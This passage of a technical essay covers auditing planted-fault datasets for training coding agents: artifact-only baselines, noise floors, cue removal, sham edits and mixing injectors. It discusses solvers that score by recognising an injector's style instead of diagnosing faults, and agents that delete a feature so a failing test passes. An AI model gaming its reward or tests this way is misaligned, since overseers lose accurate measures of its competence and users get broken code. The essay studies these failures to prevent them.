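Wu and colleagues used different repositories for training and testing. The 200 training repositories share no code or datasets with the 22 in the benchmark, so the trained model could not have succeeded by remembering particular projects.

The paper does not establish that the training and benchmark faults had separate injectors. It names Claude Opus 4.8 as the injector for one experiment, which compared commercial models on the training repositories, but names no injector for the reinforcement-learning tasks or the benchmark. The software allows a different model at each step, so the injectors may have differed, but the same general procedure produced both the training and benchmark faults. Claude Opus 4.8 also supplied 654 of the 2,724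 repairs used in the main round of supervised fine-tuning. If it also planted some of those faults, the solver learned partly by imitating a model undoing its own kind of edit.

The results therefore show that the skill carries over to new projects, but not whether it carries over to faults planted by a new injector. The held-out faults used during training don't settle this either. In all three reinforcement-learning runs, the score on those faults eventually fell as training continued, which Wu and colleagues describe as overfitting. But those faults were produced by the same procedure as the training faults, in some of the same repositories. A solver that had learned patterns in how the injector plants faults could therefore score well by recognizing those patterns instead of diagnosing the faults.

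### An experiment that would decide

The benchmark already has most of the material for a decisive test. Its one-, five- and ten-fault versions include 222 distinct faults, and the oracle's second pass can plant each one alone in a clean project. An experimenter would copy each faulty project, delete the injector's comment from the copy, rename any variable that didn't match the surrounding code, and confirm that the score was just as low. The untrained and trained models would then attempt both versions.

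The untrained model is essential to the comparison because comments and names can help any reader. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Original fault | Same fault, signs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20% fixed | 18% fixed |
| Trained model | 80% fixed | 60% fixed |
| Gain from training | 60 points | 42 points |

Eighteen of the 60 points gained in training would then depend on the signs. If the trained model instead fixed 78% of the altered versions, the gain would be 60 points in both columns, and those particular signs would not explain it.

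The number of faults matters. Suppose removing the signs lowers the trained model's success by 10 points and changes the outcome for 15% of the faults. With 222 faults, the margin of error on that drop is about 5 points either way. With only 22, it is about 16 points, so the experiment could easily miss the effect. (Faults in the same project are not fully independent, which widens both margins somewhat.)

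This test covers only the signs the experimenter thinks to remove. It would miss a preference for certain files or kinds of damage, which can be detected only with faults from an injector the solver has not seen before (covered below). In the meantime, the discarded decoys offer a simpler check. If the trained model undoes them much more often than the untrained model does, without evidence that they matter, it is probably responding to the injector's style. The check should exclude decoys that change the validation score, since a solver has a legitimate reason to suspect those. Sham edits made specifically for this check would give a clearer result than the decoys.

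Giving the solver projects with no fault would test whether training has taught it to assume one. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, ran this control on the same base model, Qwen3.5-9B, after training it on short programs with single-line planted bugs. When the reward depended only on passing tests, the share of correct programs that the model left alone fell from 36.6% to 30.7%. However, its edits became safer, as the share of correct programs that failed their tests afterwards fell from 18.7% to 11.4%.

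Zhan and colleagues then added a reward for making only necessary edits. To compute it, they put each of the model's changes into the reference solution in place of the correct repair and checked whether the program still passed. The model trained this way left 51.6% of correct programs unchanged, although it had never seen one in training. Its success on faulty programs stayed about the same.

No published study appears to have isolated the use of planting artifacts in a trained research agent. The nearest experiments each lack one part:

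- *AOI* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud systems, and tested it on fault types that were new to it. The agent detected 90.9% of problems, but its success at locating them fell from 22.7% to 18.2%. The study did not add or remove signs of planting, so the cause of the fall could be something else.
- *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) dealt with a benchmark in which the fault-planting tool leaves a visible object in the records, and that object is the correct answer. With the object hidden, the paper's diagnosis system identified the affected service in 8 of 12 cases. This removes an artifact, but the study concerns a benchmark's design and not what an agent learned in training.
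- *CatchBench* (2026) requires that a simple detector of planting signs be unable to tell planted faults from clean runs. Both kinds of fault that it planted in one set of agent records failed the requirement. That exposes a weakness in the data without showing whether any agent exploits it.

The experiment on tool choice by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, did isolate a cue in an agent trained by reinforcement learning, but the agent was answering questions, not looking for faults. The experiment also suggests two conditions under which to expect the habit. The agent came to associate a cue with web search, which it had learned to use well, but not with Python, where its accuracy on the mathematics problems had barely improved. The association was also much weaker when the cue had no natural connection with searching. Both conditions could hold in *BuggyMLE*, where the model became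 good at its task and a comment defending a strange line has an obvious connection with faults.

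## Checking a set of planted faults before training on it

The experiments proposed for the benchmark by Wu and colleagues need a trained solver, so they reveal a bad set of faults only after the developer has trained one. An audit done before training needs only the planted faults and, for one step, some organic faults for comparison. It measures how much a solver could gain from signs of planting. Tests on the trained model, covered below, check whether a particular solver learns to use those signs. The steps of the audit are ordered from least to most work, because a simple count sometimes exposes a problem that makes the rest unnecessary.

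### Count where and how the faults occur

The developer first confirms the labels, since a planted fault that does no damage would distort every later figure. Mahmud at first found that most reviewing models missed 30–50% of the bugs from one generator, but some of these apparent misses came from errors in the simulations that labelled the designs.

Next, the developer makes a table with one row per fault, recording its file, the kind of edit, the number of lines changed and any comment or new name beside it. The developer can base the columns on the artifacts described earlier for each step of planting. Computing each cue's likelihood ratio also requires the same figures for untouched code.

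These counts are enough to build a simple guesser that always picks the most common answer. Sriram and Manocha planted flaws of 63 types, so a random guess at the type would be right 1.6% of the time. Always guessing "out-of-bounds read" would be right 19% of the time, since 194 of the 1,034 flaws are of that type. Some of this advantage is legitimate, because memory errors are also the most common serious flaws in real C and C++ programs. The advantage is an artifact only to the extent that out-of-bounds reads are more common among the planted flaws than among organic ones.

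A table of counts also shows which types of fault are missing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) compared its list of 23 bug types with the standard edits of PIT and mutmut, two tools that test a test suite by making small changes to code. Those edits covered only 10 of the 23 types. The bugs they produce were also too easy, as leading models repaired at least 90% of them in a pilot.

A rule based on one count can even beat a trained model. *RXSynth* includes a test with 170 real Java bugs, in which a model sees the faulty and repaired versions of a method and must pick the faulty one. Repairs usually add code, so a rule that picks the shorter version scores 84.7%, with half credit for ties. CodeBERT and CodeT5, two small language models trained on planted pairs, scored 70.4% and 74.8%. On the 36 pairs where the repair did not lengthen the method, both scored about 50%, no better than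 guessing. Length is a cue to repairs in general, not to planting, but without the rule for comparison, the models' scores would have looked like evidence that they understood the bugs.

### Train a model that sees no behaviour

Simple counts miss weak cues that become strong when combined. An *artifact-only baseline* combines them. It is a model trained on the task without the evidence needed for an honest solution, so any score above chance must come from something else.

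The idea became well known through work on language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To build the largest data sets, researchers showed paid workers a sentence and had them write one new sentence of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the new sentences alone. It chose the right label 67% of the time on one data set, even though the task should be close to impossible without the original sentence. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34%.

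The workers had habits, as injectors do. To contradict a sentence, they often added a word such as "nobody", or mentioned a cat when the original described a dog. Their instructions included an example with the words "animals" and "outdoors", and both words became signs that a sentence followed from the original. The example probably led the workers to use those words, and examples in an injector's prompt could have the same effect.

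Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten data sets. Their model beat guessing the most common label on six of them. On one, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which read both sentences, had scored 80.6%. They recommended reporting such a baseline with every new data set. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues when language models replaced the workers who wrote the sentences. A classifier trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on people's, so switching to a different injector model may leave many of the same artifacts.

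*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) applied the idea to code. Most research on detecting security flaws with machine learning gives a model a single function to classify as vulnerable or not. For more than 90% of the functions in the most popular data sets, nobody could tell without seeing more of the program. For instance, a function that divides by one of its arguments is dangerous only if some caller can pass it a zero. Yet a classifier given only word counts scored about as well as leading detectors. These flaws were real rather than planted, so a collection of organic faults can have artifacts too.

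For planted faults in whole projects, the baseline scores every function on surface features, such as words in comments, the length of names, layout and the file's place in the project, and picks the function with the highest score. It never runs the program or uses error messages. It also must not use the size of the edit or anything else that requires the clean copy, because the solver will not have that copy. A separate baseline that uses only the problem description tests whether the description reveals the fault.

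Training and test tasks should come from different projects, and the training set should not include planted faults modelled on a test example. *RXSynth* measures accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a classifier scores a random faulty method above a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on planted bugs reached 0.83 on real ones when its training set included bugs modelled on those in the test, even though none of the planted methods was an exact copy. Without those bugs, seven kinds of model scored between 0.55 and 0.61.

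### Compare planted faults with organic ones

Another way to look for artifacts is to train a classifier to separate planted faults from organic ones. A high score does not prove that planting left signs, because any two collections differ for other reasons. One may come from older projects or from teams that write longer functions.

The developer therefore needs a *noise floor*, which is how well the same kind of classifier separates two sets of organic faults. Suppose the classifier separates planted from organic faults with an AUC of 0.72, and one organic set from another with an AUC of 0.70. The planted faults are then about as unusual as a second organic set would be. If the figures were 0.90 and 0.70, the classifier would be detecting something peculiar to planting. Matching the planted and organic sets also helps. In its blinded comparisons, *WitnessGym* paired 700 planted patches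 with 700 historical ones of similar size from the same projects. It reversed the historical repairs so that every patch turned working code into faulty code.

A low score does not rule out signs of planting. A classifier that labels 110 of 200 faults correctly, or 55%, has a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 62%, which includes both chance (50%) and values high enough to be a real advantage. *WitnessGym* set a stricter standard, requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between 45% and 55%. Its two judging models met this standard, with intervals of 49.1–54.2% and 49.6–54.6%. However, those models did not practise on labelled patches first, and a classifier used in an audit should.

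Planted faults can also stand out by what they lack. *RXSynth* compared how often 13 programming constructs appeared in real methods and in methods planted to resemble real bugs. Of 85 comparisons, 11 showed a significant difference, and in all 11 the planted methods had fewer of the construct. For one type of string error, real methods averaged 0.86 array accesses and planted ones 0.02. The injector had reproduced the bug but left out much of the unrelated code that surrounds it in real methods.

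### A noise floor in practice

Sriram and Manocha's CyberForge provides a detailed example of a comparison with a noise floor. It uses two methods to plant security flaws in C and C++ projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz service.

One pipeline starts with functions that a project's existing fuzzers can reach and ranks them by how likely an input is to trigger a flaw there. A language model then weakens a safety check with a minimal edit. The other pipeline looks beyond the code those fuzzers can reach, either picking functions that resemble ones with known past flaws or having agents explore the project for promising places to plant a flaw. After the edit, other agents trace how outside input could reach the flaw and write a program to trigger it.

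Both pipelines accept a flaw only if the project's own tests still pass and the triggering program exposes the flaw in the altered version but not in the original. This avoids the failing test that comes with most planted bugs, but only 1,034 of 16,172 attempts passed. The accepted flaws are in 80 projects, with 643 from the fuzzer-guided pipeline and 391 from the other.

The median edit changes two lines. In Guetzli, an image compressor, the injector deleted the line that checks whether a block of metadata is as long as its stated length. A 504-byte file can then contain a block with a stated length of 65,535 bytes, which makes the program read far past the end of the file. The deletion leaves no comment or new name for a solver to notice.

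To compare these edits with real ones, Sriram and Manocha did not train a classifier. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of planted flaws whose edit touches at most *x* functions, and *G*(*x*) is the same share for real flaws. A distance of 0.165 means the two shares differ by at most 16.5 percentage points. The real flaws were the 300 in SEC-bench, a test of security agents. The noise floor was the distance between SEC-bench's two parts, which come from different sources.

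| What the edit changes | Planted against real | Real against real (noise floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 0.165 | 0.190 |
| Number of files | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Number of hunks | 0.243 | 0.205 |

The paper bases its main claim of realism on the first measure, the only one below the floor. Sriram and Manocha also list changed lines and added lines among their measures but give no distances for them. The floor is probably too high, because it compares 200 flaws with 100. On a continuous measure, two random samples of those sizes from the same source would differ by about 0.11 on average, compared with about 0.06 for samples of 1,034 and 300. A fairer floor would use samples of equal size throughout. All these measures describe the edit, which a solver never sees, so they are weak evidence about the cues in the finished project.

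The planted flaws did make useful training material. Two teacher models tried to repair them, and Sriram and Manocha fine-tuned three sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model, the smallest of which is E4B, on the successful attempts. They tested the fine-tuned models on 150 real flaws from SEC-bench and on PatchEval, a set of 230 real flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python.

| Model and test | Before | Gemma 4 31B as teacher | GPT-5.4-mini as teacher |
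|---|---|---|---|
| E4B, SEC-bench | 6.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| 12B, SEC-bench | 8.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| 31B, SEC-bench | 58.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| E4B, PatchEval | 2.6% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| 12B, PatchEval | 3.9% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| 31B, PatchEval | 12.2% | 12.4% | 14.8% |

The gains on SEC-bench run from 3.3 to 14.7 points. Its faults are real, so, as on SWE-bench Lite, recognising the injector cannot explain the gains. Better working habits explain some of them. After training, the 12B model tested its repair after editing in 83% of tasks, up from 21%, but its success rate in those tasks stayed flat. The 31B model nearly always tested its repairs even before training, and its success rate rose by 10 points. These results don't show that the data was useful because its flaws resembled real ones. Showing that would require a comparison with a second set of flaws that had obvious signs of planting.

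### Remove the cues and measure again

When a baseline does well, the developer removes one kind of cue at a time, confirms that the fault still does the same damage, and retrains the baseline. The fall in its score shows how much it relied on that cue.

In *Evaluating Biased Synthetic Data Effects on Large Language Model-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), Germano, Vieira and colleagues removed the obvious cues from Juliet, a NIST collection of 64,099 artificial C and C++ flaws, each with a repaired version. They deleted comments marking the flaw and replaced names containing "good" or "bad" with neutral ones such as `FUN0`. Two structural cues remained. Functions declared `static void` appeared in 99.7% of the sound files and 8.3% of the vulnerable ones. A function that only called others in turn appeared in 99.6% of the sound files and 0.01% of the vulnerable ones.

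They then trained CodeBERT on two versions of the collection, one that kept the structural cues and one without them.

| Training data | Accuracy with structural cues | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| With structural cues | 99.6% | 63.0% |
| Without them | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The model trained with the cues had learned to treat their absence as a sign of a flaw. On the cleaned files, it flagged 99.6% of the vulnerable ones, but it also flagged most of the sound ones.

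The other model's success is weaker evidence than it looks. The 98.6% figure includes results on versions of files from its training set. The 98.5% figure comes from held-out files in the same artificial collection, and Germano and colleagues acknowledge that these files may contain cues they overlooked. They found the two patterns by hand and did not test either model on real code.

Removing cues can create new ones. If the developer removes only the injector's comments, an uncommented line in a well-commented file becomes suspicious, so the developer should strip or rewrite comments throughout the project. The same goes for names and layout. Discarding the tasks that the baseline solves carries the same risk. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if all contradictions containing "no" are removed from a natural language inference dataset, the word becomes a sign of the other two labels,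 entailment and neutral.

### When a high score is innocent

A good reader can find some faults without running anything, and a baseline that reads words in context might too. For example, Wu and colleagues planted a fault that used a sorting function that returns the order of the predictions where the program needed their ranks. If the baseline recognized that mistake, its score would reflect the fault itself rather than signs of planting. Restricting the baseline to word counts and layout reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the wrong function's name is also a word the baseline can count.

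To separate the two explanations, the developer also runs the baseline on projects that contain only sham edits (how to make them is covered below).

| How often the baseline picks a planted fault | How often it picks a sham edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Often | It responds to the injector's style or favourite places |
| Often | Rarely | It sees what is wrong, or the sham edits differ in style |
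| Rarely | Rarely | Its features carry little information about either |

A model that calls everything faulty can score well on a test that contains only faulty code. When GPT-5.5 was shown one Java method at a time from *RXSynth*'s real bugs, it called 97.6% of the faulty methods faulty but judged only 41.2% of the repaired ones fault-free.

### A worked audit of 200 tasks

Suppose a developer has 200 tasks, each with one faulty function among 50 candidates. Guessing at random would find the fault in 2% of tasks, or 4 of the 200. The developer decides in advance to accept the set only if the upper end of the baseline's 95% interval is below 10%. The 10% threshold is the developer's judgement of how much help from signs of planting is tolerable.

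For a share *p* of *n* tasks, the Wilson interval, which works well for small shares, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The developer divides the projects into five groups and tests the baseline on each group after training it only on the other four. This tests every task once, without training the baseline on that task's project first.

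| Check | Functions picked correctly | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser using only file and function length | 8 | 4% | 2.0–7.7% |
| Baseline on planted faults | 46 | 23% | 17.7–29.3% |
| Same baseline, sham edits in place of the faults | 40 | 20% | 15.0–26.1% |
| Same baseline, same functions left untouched | 6 | 3% | 1.4–6.4% |
| Baseline retrained after removing all comments | 10 | 5% | 2.7–9.0% |

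A result of 23% means the set fails. The baseline picks the same functions almost as often when the edit is harmless, but rarely when they are unedited, so it is responding mainly to the injector's style. The extra 3 points on real faults could easily be chance.

Comments are the main cue. After the developer removes comments from every project and confirms the damage from each fault, the upper end of the interval is 9.0%, and the developer accepts the cleaned set. The lower end is still above 2%, so some weaker cue remains.

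With only 20 tasks, one correct pick is also 5%, but its interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6%, which is too wide to support a decision either way. As before, the true intervals are somewhat wider if several tasks share a project.

### What the audit cannot find

A baseline can detect only cues that its features express. Word counts do not show that a function only calls others in turn, which is why the pattern in Juliet was easy to miss. Germano and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, of which six had disguised the revealing names and none had removed the two structural cues. Source-code features also cannot show patterns in how planted faults behave, such as when an injector's faults always ruin the first training epoch.

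A strong solver may succeed where a weak baseline fails, so a small model's failure does not rule out signs of planting. On the 36 Java pairs without the length cue, CodeBERT and CodeT5 were guessing, but GPT-5.5 was right 94.4% of the time. It may well have understood the bugs. The developer should repeat the audit with the strongest model available, still without letting it run the code, and use sham edits to tell whether it understands the bugs or recognises the injector.

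Training tests environments harder than any audit does. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a reinforcement learning run, even though the environments had been audited beforehand. The problems it describes include answer leaks and broken tasks, such as feedback that revealed the names of hidden tests. Such defects are easier to notice than an agent's reliance on signs that a fault was planted.

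## Planting faults in several ways

If an audit finds a cue that the developer cannot remove, the developer can still make it less useful. The developer can plant faults by several methods, so that a solver gains little from learning any one signature, or add harmless changes that carry the same signature as the faults.

| Source of faults | What speaks for it | What a solver could still learn |
|---|---|---|
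| Several language models | Easy to add, and each has its own style and favourite faults | Habits that the models share |
| Mutation rules | Very cheap, with no model's comments or names | A short list of edits |
| Reverting historical fixes | People really made these mistakes | References to code that is no longer there |
| Faults modelled on bug reports | They lie near code that users have complained about | A list of fault patterns |
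| Accidents while an agent adds a feature | Nobody chose the place or type of fault | A large, recent addition |

A developer can also get more variety from a single injector. Chen and colleagues raised their injector's sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. The variety of bug types per file rose from 0.53 bits at temperature 0 to 1.17 bits at 0.6. At temperature 1.0, variety fell and only 23% of the bugs were usable, down from 69%. They also increased variety by training the injector on fixes from 100 projects instead of five, while keeping the number of examples at 2,000.

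### Faults modelled on bug reports

*IBIR* (Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2020) describes iBiR, an injector that imitates faults users have reported. Given a resolved bug report and the project's source code, iBiR ranks statements by how well their wording matches the report, so a complaint about parsing dates leads to code that mentions dates and parsing. It then applies common repairs in reverse at the best matches. For example, where a repair tool would add a missing condition, iBiR removes one. It discards any result that does not compile.

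Khanfir and colleagues tested iBiR on 157 real Java faults, planting up to 100 imitations of each. They measured how closely an imitation behaved like the original by comparing the tests that each one broke:

similarity = shared failing tests / √(tests broken by the planted fault × tests broken by the real one)

If a planted fault breaks nine tests, the real fault breaks four, and they have three of those tests in common, their similarity is 3/√(9 × 4) = 0.5. iBiR's faults averaged 0.166, while random mutations across the project averaged 0.002. When both methods worked only in the class that had contained the real fault, the averages were 0.240 and 0.114. Most of iBiR's advantage therefore came from choosing the right part of the program.

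iBiR is useful for training tasks mainly because it uses bug reports to choose where to plant faults, so the locations do not depend on an injector's preferences. Its fault patterns still come from a fixed list, which a solver could learn. Khanfir and colleagues built iBiR to evaluate test suites and did not train an agent on its faults.

### Deliberate bugs and accidental ones

*BugPilot* (Sonwane et al., 2025) compares bugs that an agent plants on purpose with bugs it causes by accident. The same agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, produced both kinds. In *BugInstruct*, the researchers told it to plant a subtle bug that would need a debugger to find. In *FeatAdd*, they told it to add a feature of its own choosing without breaking anything, and they kept the result if an existing test failed. If every test passed, the agent had to keep changing the code until one failed, so some of these bugs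 may be less accidental than others.

The FeatAdd bugs covered the types more evenly than the deliberate ones, and their mix was similar to that of human-written changes. Most BugInstruct bugs involved stale or wrongly shared data, but the prompt suggests five kinds of bug, all involving shared or unexpectedly altered data. Different suggestions would probably have produced a different mix, so the narrow range may not result from planting bugs on purpose.

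The researchers then measured how often three models could repair each kind of bug.

| Source | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Average size of the change, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real bugs) | 66.9% | 65.7% | 29.3% | 394 |
| R2E-Gym (reverted commits) | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% | 353 |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% | 598 |
| BugInstruct | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% | 435 |
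| FeatAdd | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% | 4,376 |

FeatAdd bugs were the hardest for the two stronger models, while GPT-4o had more trouble with BugInstruct.

In the training experiment, Sonwane and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,621 successful repairs of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs. They then trained separate versions of that model, each on about 1,200 further repairs from a single source, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified.

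| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| BugInstruct | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
| FeatAdd | 51.9% |

The paper describes this as a gain of 2 points with half the data. The 2 points are FeatAdd's lead over BugInstruct, but the amount of data is less clear. The introduction compares 1,200 repairs with 2,300, but the methods section lists 1,200 for each source.

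The gain is also uncertain. Each score averages three runs on 500 problems, and about a quarter of the problems were solved in some runs but not others. The margin of error on the difference between two models is therefore about 2.1 points, not counting variation between training runs. FeatAdd's lead over BugInstruct is close to that margin, and its 1.2-point lead over R2E-Gym could easily be chance. Further fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on FeatAdd lowered its score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

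Reinforcement learning on FeatAdd bugs did slightly better, reaching 52.4% with the larger model and 42.2% with the smaller one. Sonwane and colleagues did not run it on bugs from the other sources, so these results cannot show that accidental bugs are better for reinforcement learning.

### Accident, size and difficulty

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the bugs being accidental. FeatAdd bugs were also harder, and the changes that introduced them were about 11 times as large as those in SWE-bench Verified, partly because the prompt asked for a complex feature with related changes in at least two files. SWE-smith's bugs were closer to the real ones in both difficulty and size of change.

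Accidental bugs are not always harder, either. Chen and colleagues repeated the FeatAdd method in 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and compared its bugs with deliberate ones from the same model. Two of four solvers repaired the FeatAdd bugs more often, and the other two repaired them less often. The method was also expensive, at 2.29 million tokens per task, compared with about 17,000 for their own injector, and it produced few usable bugs. Sonwane and colleagues expect the supply of accidents to shrink as models improve, and suggest having the model under training cause them instead. (In self-play, a solver's failed repairs can become new faults, as described below.)

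The size of the change is a sign of planting. On average, a FeatAdd change created 2.4 files and added or edited 206 lines of code and 233 lines of documentation. A solver could learn to look for and remove a heavily documented feature that little else in the project uses.

This could work well in one of the paper's examples, where the agent added a category of technology data to Faker, a library that generates made-up names and addresses. A test failed because it expected a fixed list of categories. Deleting the new category would make the test pass, but a maintainer who wanted the feature would update the test's list instead. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) examines the same problem in coding agents that repair violations of a project's design rules, where an agent removes a defect by removing the feature that contains it.

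A fairer comparison would keep the feature in both versions of the project. The developer would repair the broken test without removing the feature and treat the result as the clean project. The fault would be only the small difference between the two versions. The developer could plant a deliberate fault in the same function, choose pairs of faults that a separate model repairs equally often, and train one solver on each set. Features that broke nothing could go into both sets, so a new feature would no longer reveal where the fault was.

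### Five injectors with one habit in common

Suppose five injectors each plant a fifth of the faults. Each has its own cue, which appears on 60% of its faults and 1% of clean sites, as in the earlier example. A solver can learn all five cues and look for any of them. At least one appears on about 62% of faulty sites and 4.9% of clean ones, so the likelihood ratio drops from 60 to about 13. In a project with 400 sites, about 20 clean sites would have a cue. If the faulty site also has one, the solver would find it on about the eleventh try on average, compared with the third with a single injector and the 200th without using cues.

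Now suppose all five injectors also write defensive comments, again on 60% of their faults. The likelihood ratio of this shared cue is

[(0.60 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 5] / 0.01 = 60

This is the same ratio as with one injector. If one of the five injectors wrote such comments no more often than ordinary programmers do, the ratio would still be 48. If four did, it would be about 13.

Language models have individual styles. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, trained a classifier that identified with 95.8% accuracy which of five models had written a program, and with 88.5% accuracy when there were 20 models. A solver might therefore learn several models' signatures separately.

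But models with different styles can still share habits. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes unrealistic bugs whose variable names or values mention the bug, such as a string containing "bug introduction". Both GPT-4 and smaller open models produced them.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the variety of accidental faults. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same program using different models and programming languages. They ran 48 of the versions on a million inputs. On 429 of them, at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

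In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much programs gain from voting on the right output. With five programs, the gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the prompt or programming language, so a developer who wants more varied accidental faults should change the model first.

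The *effective number* of injectors gives a rough idea of how much variety a mixture contains. If *n* injectors all have the same correlation *r* with one another, one common measure is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*²)

Five injectors count as about 3.7 independent ones if their correlation is 0.3, 2.0 if it is 0.6, and only 1.2 if it is 0.9. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applied a general form of this measure to the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images, and found an effective number of 2.86. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture. These studies measured mistakes in answers, not habits in planting faults, so a developer would have to measure the correlation between injectors directly, for example by giving every injector the same clean projects and comparing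 how often each one chooses each function to plant a fault in.

Injectors can share a style even when the correlation between where they plant faults is low. To check for a shared style, the developer can train the audit's artifact-only baseline on one injector's faults and test it on another's. If the baseline still does well, the two injectors probably share a cue. Combining different methods, such as mutation rules and reverted fixes, is more likely to avoid shared cues than adding another language model.

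No published study appears to have varied the number of injectors while keeping the amount, size and difficulty of the training tasks constant. Sonwane and colleagues' best model solved 54.6% of SWE-bench Verified after training on all their sources except BugInstruct, but it also trained on about 9,000 repairs instead of 7,000. Wu and colleagues found that training on mixed difficulties transferred better than training on only easy or only hard faults. This supports varying the tasks, but it does not test different injectors.

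### Sham edits

Sham edits can weaken a cue even when every injector shares it. In the label example, a planted fault and a matching sham edit could look like this:

```
val_labels = (val_labels + 1) % 10   # keeps metadata IDs aligned; do not remove
val_labels = (val_labels + 10) % 10  # keeps metadata IDs in range; do not remove
```

The first line shifts every label by one. The second leaves labels from 0 to 9 unchanged, because adding 10 does not affect the remainder after division by 10.

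If the developer asks the injector for a harmless edit instead of a fault, the different instruction may also change the style in which the injector writes. Using one model to specify the change and another to write it is safer, as Chen and colleagues do in one version of their injector. The second model would write both the faults and the harmless edits without being told which was which.

Failed attempts to plant faults are an easy source of sham edits, but some may contain real faults that the tests missed. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) offers nine kinds of rewrite for Java that preserve a method's behaviour, such as catching every exception and throwing it again. A solver could learn to recognise these rewrites as harmless, so the developer should apply them to some faulty code too.

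*Harmony Harness* (2026) uses a similar control to test a judge that looks for edits tailored to a benchmark. The test includes both bad edits and legitimate edits that look suspicious. Without the suspicious-looking legitimate edits, it would measure the judge's false-alarm rate only on changes that were easy to accept.

### Checking that a sham edit is harmless

Ugare and Chandra note that no general procedure can prove that two programs always behave alike. They instead treat two patches as equivalent if every test gives the same result for both. That standard is too weak for sham edits, because a fault may be in code that no test checks. The developer should also compare the two versions' outputs on many ordinary, extreme and random inputs.

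In a machine-learning project, checking that an edit is harmless by comparing final scores can take many training runs. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Five runs with the edit and five without would give a margin of error of about 0.7 points on the difference, so the edit could still be doing noticeable harm. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points would take about 48 runs of each version. Fixing the random seed and comparing the data, the predictions and the loss after each training step takes much less compute. If these match exactly, the edit had no effect on that run. If the edit changes the order in which the program draws random numbers, they will differ even when the edit is harmless, and the developer should usually discard the edit.

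### How many sham edits to use

Planted faults and sham edits have the same style, so the cue's likelihood ratio between them should be 1. But a solver also compares faulty sites with all the untouched code. The table again uses the 400-site project, where a cue appears on 60% of the injector's edits and 1% of untouched sites. The last column assumes a second, independent cue of the same strength.

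| Sham edits per fault | Likelihood ratio of one cue | Chance that a site with one cue is faulty | Chance that a site with both cues is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 13% | 90% |
| 1 | 52 | 12% | 47% |
| 4 | 38 | 9% | 20% |
| 9 | 26 | 6% | 10% |

Sham edits help only modestly against a solver that uses a single cue, because about four untouched sites already have that cue by chance. They help more against a solver that combines cues. With *s* sham edits per fault, the probability that a site is faulty, judged by style alone, never exceeds 1/(1 + *s*), however many cues the solver uses. Four per fault is a reasonable starting point, since it limits that probability to 20%. The number should vary between projects so that the solver cannot learn to expect four harmless edits and one fault.

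Even with these probabilities, the solver could earn full marks by undoing every edit in the injector's style, since that would remove the fault and undoing the sham edits would do no harm. One remedy is a penalty for unnecessary changes, similar to the reward that Zhan and colleagues used. Another is to make some sham edits to code that the project needs. For example, if the metadata IDs really do start at 1, the script must subtract 1 from each label. The injector could rewrite that line in its usual style and add a defensive comment, so that a solver that deleted the line without checking it would break the project.

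### Projects with nothing wrong

Some projects should contain only sham edits or no edits, and the solver should be rewarded for reporting that nothing is broken. Current agents often change code that needs no repair. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports in projects where the correct repair was already in place. The agents still changed the program's code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Gloaguen and colleagues think this bias probably comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that almost always require a change.

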